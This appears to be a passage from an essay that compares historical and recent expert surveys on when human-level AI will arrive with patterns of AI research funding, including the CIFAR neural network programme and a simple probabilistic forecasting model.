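The respondents answered before Lighthill's report came out, since Michie's article lists it as still to be published. The British cut that followed fits their median answer, because few governments pay for something 50 years away. But about a third of the respondents expected human-level AI by 1992, so the cut didn't show that experts had given up. The median forecast held up better than the 1992 one. Human-level AI hadn't arrived by 2022, but ChatGPT came out that November, and within a year the median forecast on Metaculus was 2039. Grace points out that most later surveys gave waits of 30 to 40 years, so computer scientists were less optimistic just before the cuts than their successors were afterwards.

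In 1972, ten AI researchers, including Michie and McCarthy, met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social effects of their work. Powell (2023) argues that threats to their funding shaped what they said. If so, forecasts and budgets from those years aren't independent evidence, and a close match between them would prove little.

### Optimists without money

Between 2006 and 2011, three small polls on human-level AI gave very different answers, probably because they reached different kinds of people. At AI@50, a 2006 conference, 41% of respondents said computers would need more than 50 years to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said it would never happen. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the number of respondents is unknown, many were probably students, and some may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness.

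In 2009, 21 people attending AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general AI, were much more hopeful. Their median dates for a 50% chance were 2030 for AI with the abilities of a third-grader, 2040 for AI that could pass as human in conversation and 2045 for Nobel-quality science. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) compares those dates with its own poll of 35 people at another conference, who gave a 50% chance of a machine that could replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks" by 2050. The paper advises treating the results with great caution because the participants had selected themselves.

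People who attend a conference on building AGI are likely to think AGI is close. Yet even the AGI-09 group was too cautious about science, if the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as Nobel-quality work, because the proof came 19 years before the group's median date for such work. Funding in 2010 was in line with the views of the sceptics at AI@50, and DeepMind struggled to find anyone who would fund work based on the optimists' view. A funder could have found experts to justify either investing or declining.

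The AGI-09 pollsters also asked participants what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that most thought it wouldn't help much. Several thought it would slow the field down, because researchers would spend their time on administration and making money. Others said that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, or that large programmes built around one approach, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project, had failed before. The pollsters considered these doubts sincere, since the participants would have been the first to benefit from the money.

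The hypothetical funding moved participants' forecasts by only a few years, although AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that a typing error led some of them to consider $1 billion instead. Companies have since spent far more than $100 billion a year, mostly on one approach, and AI has advanced faster than the participants expected. This is evidence against their answer, but it isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how far AI would have advanced with less money.

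### Who paid for neural networks

The same participants also said which technical approach they thought most promising. Probability theory had the most supporters of any approach on the list, which included formal neural networks, and most participants preferred to combine several methods. Neural networks later produced nearly all the progress that surprised them.

Neural network research received little funding at the time. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began a programme led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. It cost well under $1 million a year and let a scattered group of researchers meet and share ideas while most of the field preferred other methods. Ordinary university grants paid for much of the other work on neural networks. DARPA started a modest programme called Deep Learning in 2009,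 and Microsoft's speech researchers began working with Hinton's group at about the same time.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With five guesses per photograph, the network missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took about six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

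The large sums came afterwards. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013, reportedly for $44 million, several times the most that CIFAR's programme could have cost by then. Facebook hired LeCun that December to run a new AI laboratory, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

Large investments followed a small early one. Someone who had judged expert opinion by the size of budgets in 2011 would have missed a small group of well-informed people who were right. CIFAR's decision isn't evidence that its managers foresaw any of this, because a programme that cheap is worth running even at very long odds, like the $1 million test in the earlier example of staged funding. The case is also famous because it worked, and few people write about the other small programmes that backed ideas that failed.

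AI research budgets also left out some of what made the result possible. Video-game players had paid for the development of the graphics cards, and people who had never heard of neural networks had taken the photographs and put them online.

### What 2,778 researchers said

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is the largest survey. It covers 2,778 researchers who answered in October 2023 and 738 who answered in 2022, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The 2023 response rate was about 15%, according to AI Impacts, but Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. They also caution that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

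The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming that science continued without major disruption. It concerned feasibility, not adoption. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The wording of the question made a large difference. A second group, asked about occupations instead of tasks, gave a combined forecast of a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The two groups' 50% dates are about 70 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The second group had first considered particular jobs, including surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away.

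The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, and they put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers put that date 34 years away.

These effects make it hard to say whether spending matched expert opinion at all. Linear interpolation between the two main forecasts gives about a 16% chance that machines can do every task by 2030. Someone who held that view in 2023, and gave the hypothetical laboratory a one-in-seven chance of being the winner, would put its chance of success at 2.3%, which is the break-even probability at $32 billion with a $10 trillion prize. An investor with a median date of 2047 could therefore justify a price that many people would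 call a bet on imminent AGI. If the answer about occupations implied a 5% chance by 2030, the laboratory would need nearly an even chance of being the winner to break even.

The combined forecast is also an average of individual forecasts, which varied widely. A 10% chance by 2027 could mean that most respondents gave a figure near 10%, or that a tenth of them were nearly certain and the rest nearly dismissed the idea. The second would matter more for funding, because a few convinced investors can set the price of a private company.

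### Forecasts moved first

Experts gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2061 in the 2016 survey, and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. Just over a year later, their date was 13 years earlier, at 2047. ChatGPT, released between the last two surveys, seems the most likely cause.

Capital spending by the five firms didn't rise until 2024, but their managers may have changed their minds as early as the researchers did. A researcher can change a forecast in a minute, while a data centre takes a year or two to order and build. Researchers and managers were probably responding to the same event, rather than one group following the other.

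The survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to. Respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six included proving publishable theorems and solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis.

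AI had done both by November 2026, at least seven years before the dates by which respondents had given it even odds of doing so. That month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the links that connect a network with the least total weight, and credited its main ideas entirely to AI, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Finding and patching security flaws was another milestone in the survey. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found.

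Researchers were too cautious in their forecasts of AI progress in mathematics. Spending pointed in the right direction, but that is only partly evidence of good forecasting, because the money also paid for some of the progress.

### What money buys

Money pays for computing power and researchers, so a forecast that attracts funding can help bring about what it predicts. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on growth, devised a method that shows how large this effect might be. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes it as reasoning from the position of someone who knows only how long people have tried to build AGI, how much effort they have put in and that they haven't succeeded. The method adapts an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

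In a simple version, each year of research is one attempt. If the first attempt had a chance of 1/N, and n attempts have failed, the chance of success in the next m attempts is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

If the chance of AGI in the first year, 1956, was 1 in 300, then after 65 years without it, the chance in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 is 16 / (299 + 65 + 16), or 4.2%. A first-year chance of 1 in 100 gives 8.9%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%. Karnofsky gives Davidson's overall best guess as 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%.

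These probabilities fall slowly as years pass without success. If the chance is 1 in 300 in the first year, it is still 1 in 365 after 65 such years. The disappointments before the funding cuts of the 1970s were therefore a weak reason to think AGI much less likely, at least for someone who had expected it to be hard.

Funding affects a forecast that counts attempts by effort instead of time. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of the computing power used to train the largest AI system counts as one attempt at AGI, the first attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of success, and 30 have failed. If cheaper chips alone bring six more doublings, the chance of AGI is 6 / (99 + 30 + 6), or 4.4%. If companies also spend a thousand times as much, that adds about ten doublings and raises the chance to 11%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology.

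This makes belief and spending hard to separate. Suppose an investment is worth making only if the chance of AGI is at least 8%. Investors who expect others to spend heavily put the chance at 11% and invest. If the same investors expect others to hold back, they put it at 4.4% and don't invest. An observer would mistake this change in what they expect of each other for a change in their view of AI. If the investors did spend and AGI arrived, their forecast would look impressive, even though their own spending had more than doubled the chance.

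Funding helps AI research only if it buys what the research lacks. In the 1980s it bought faster computers, which couldn't supply the rules that expert systems lacked. Neural networks learn from data, so they could use far more computing power. According to the history of forecasts that Karnofsky cites, the excitement in the 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow programs, so that boom wasn't a bet on AGI.

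### Same spending, different dates

Forecasts kept moving closer after 2023. Grace and colleagues note that the median on Metaculus went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power mostly pointed to the 2030s, while some leaders of the top laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Those leaders were also raising money, but that can't explain all the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

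In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had pressed Amodei about Anthropic's caution, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics.

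Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil took part in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since full automation includes physical work and matching the best AI researchers doesn't. But Erdil also gave only about a 20% chance that AI would improve fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

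The $800 billion of capital spending that Patel and Erdil were both looking at is consistent with either forecast. Even at Erdil's 20%, the hypothetical laboratory would be worth its $32 billion price to an investor who gave it a one-in-eight chance of being the company that succeeded.
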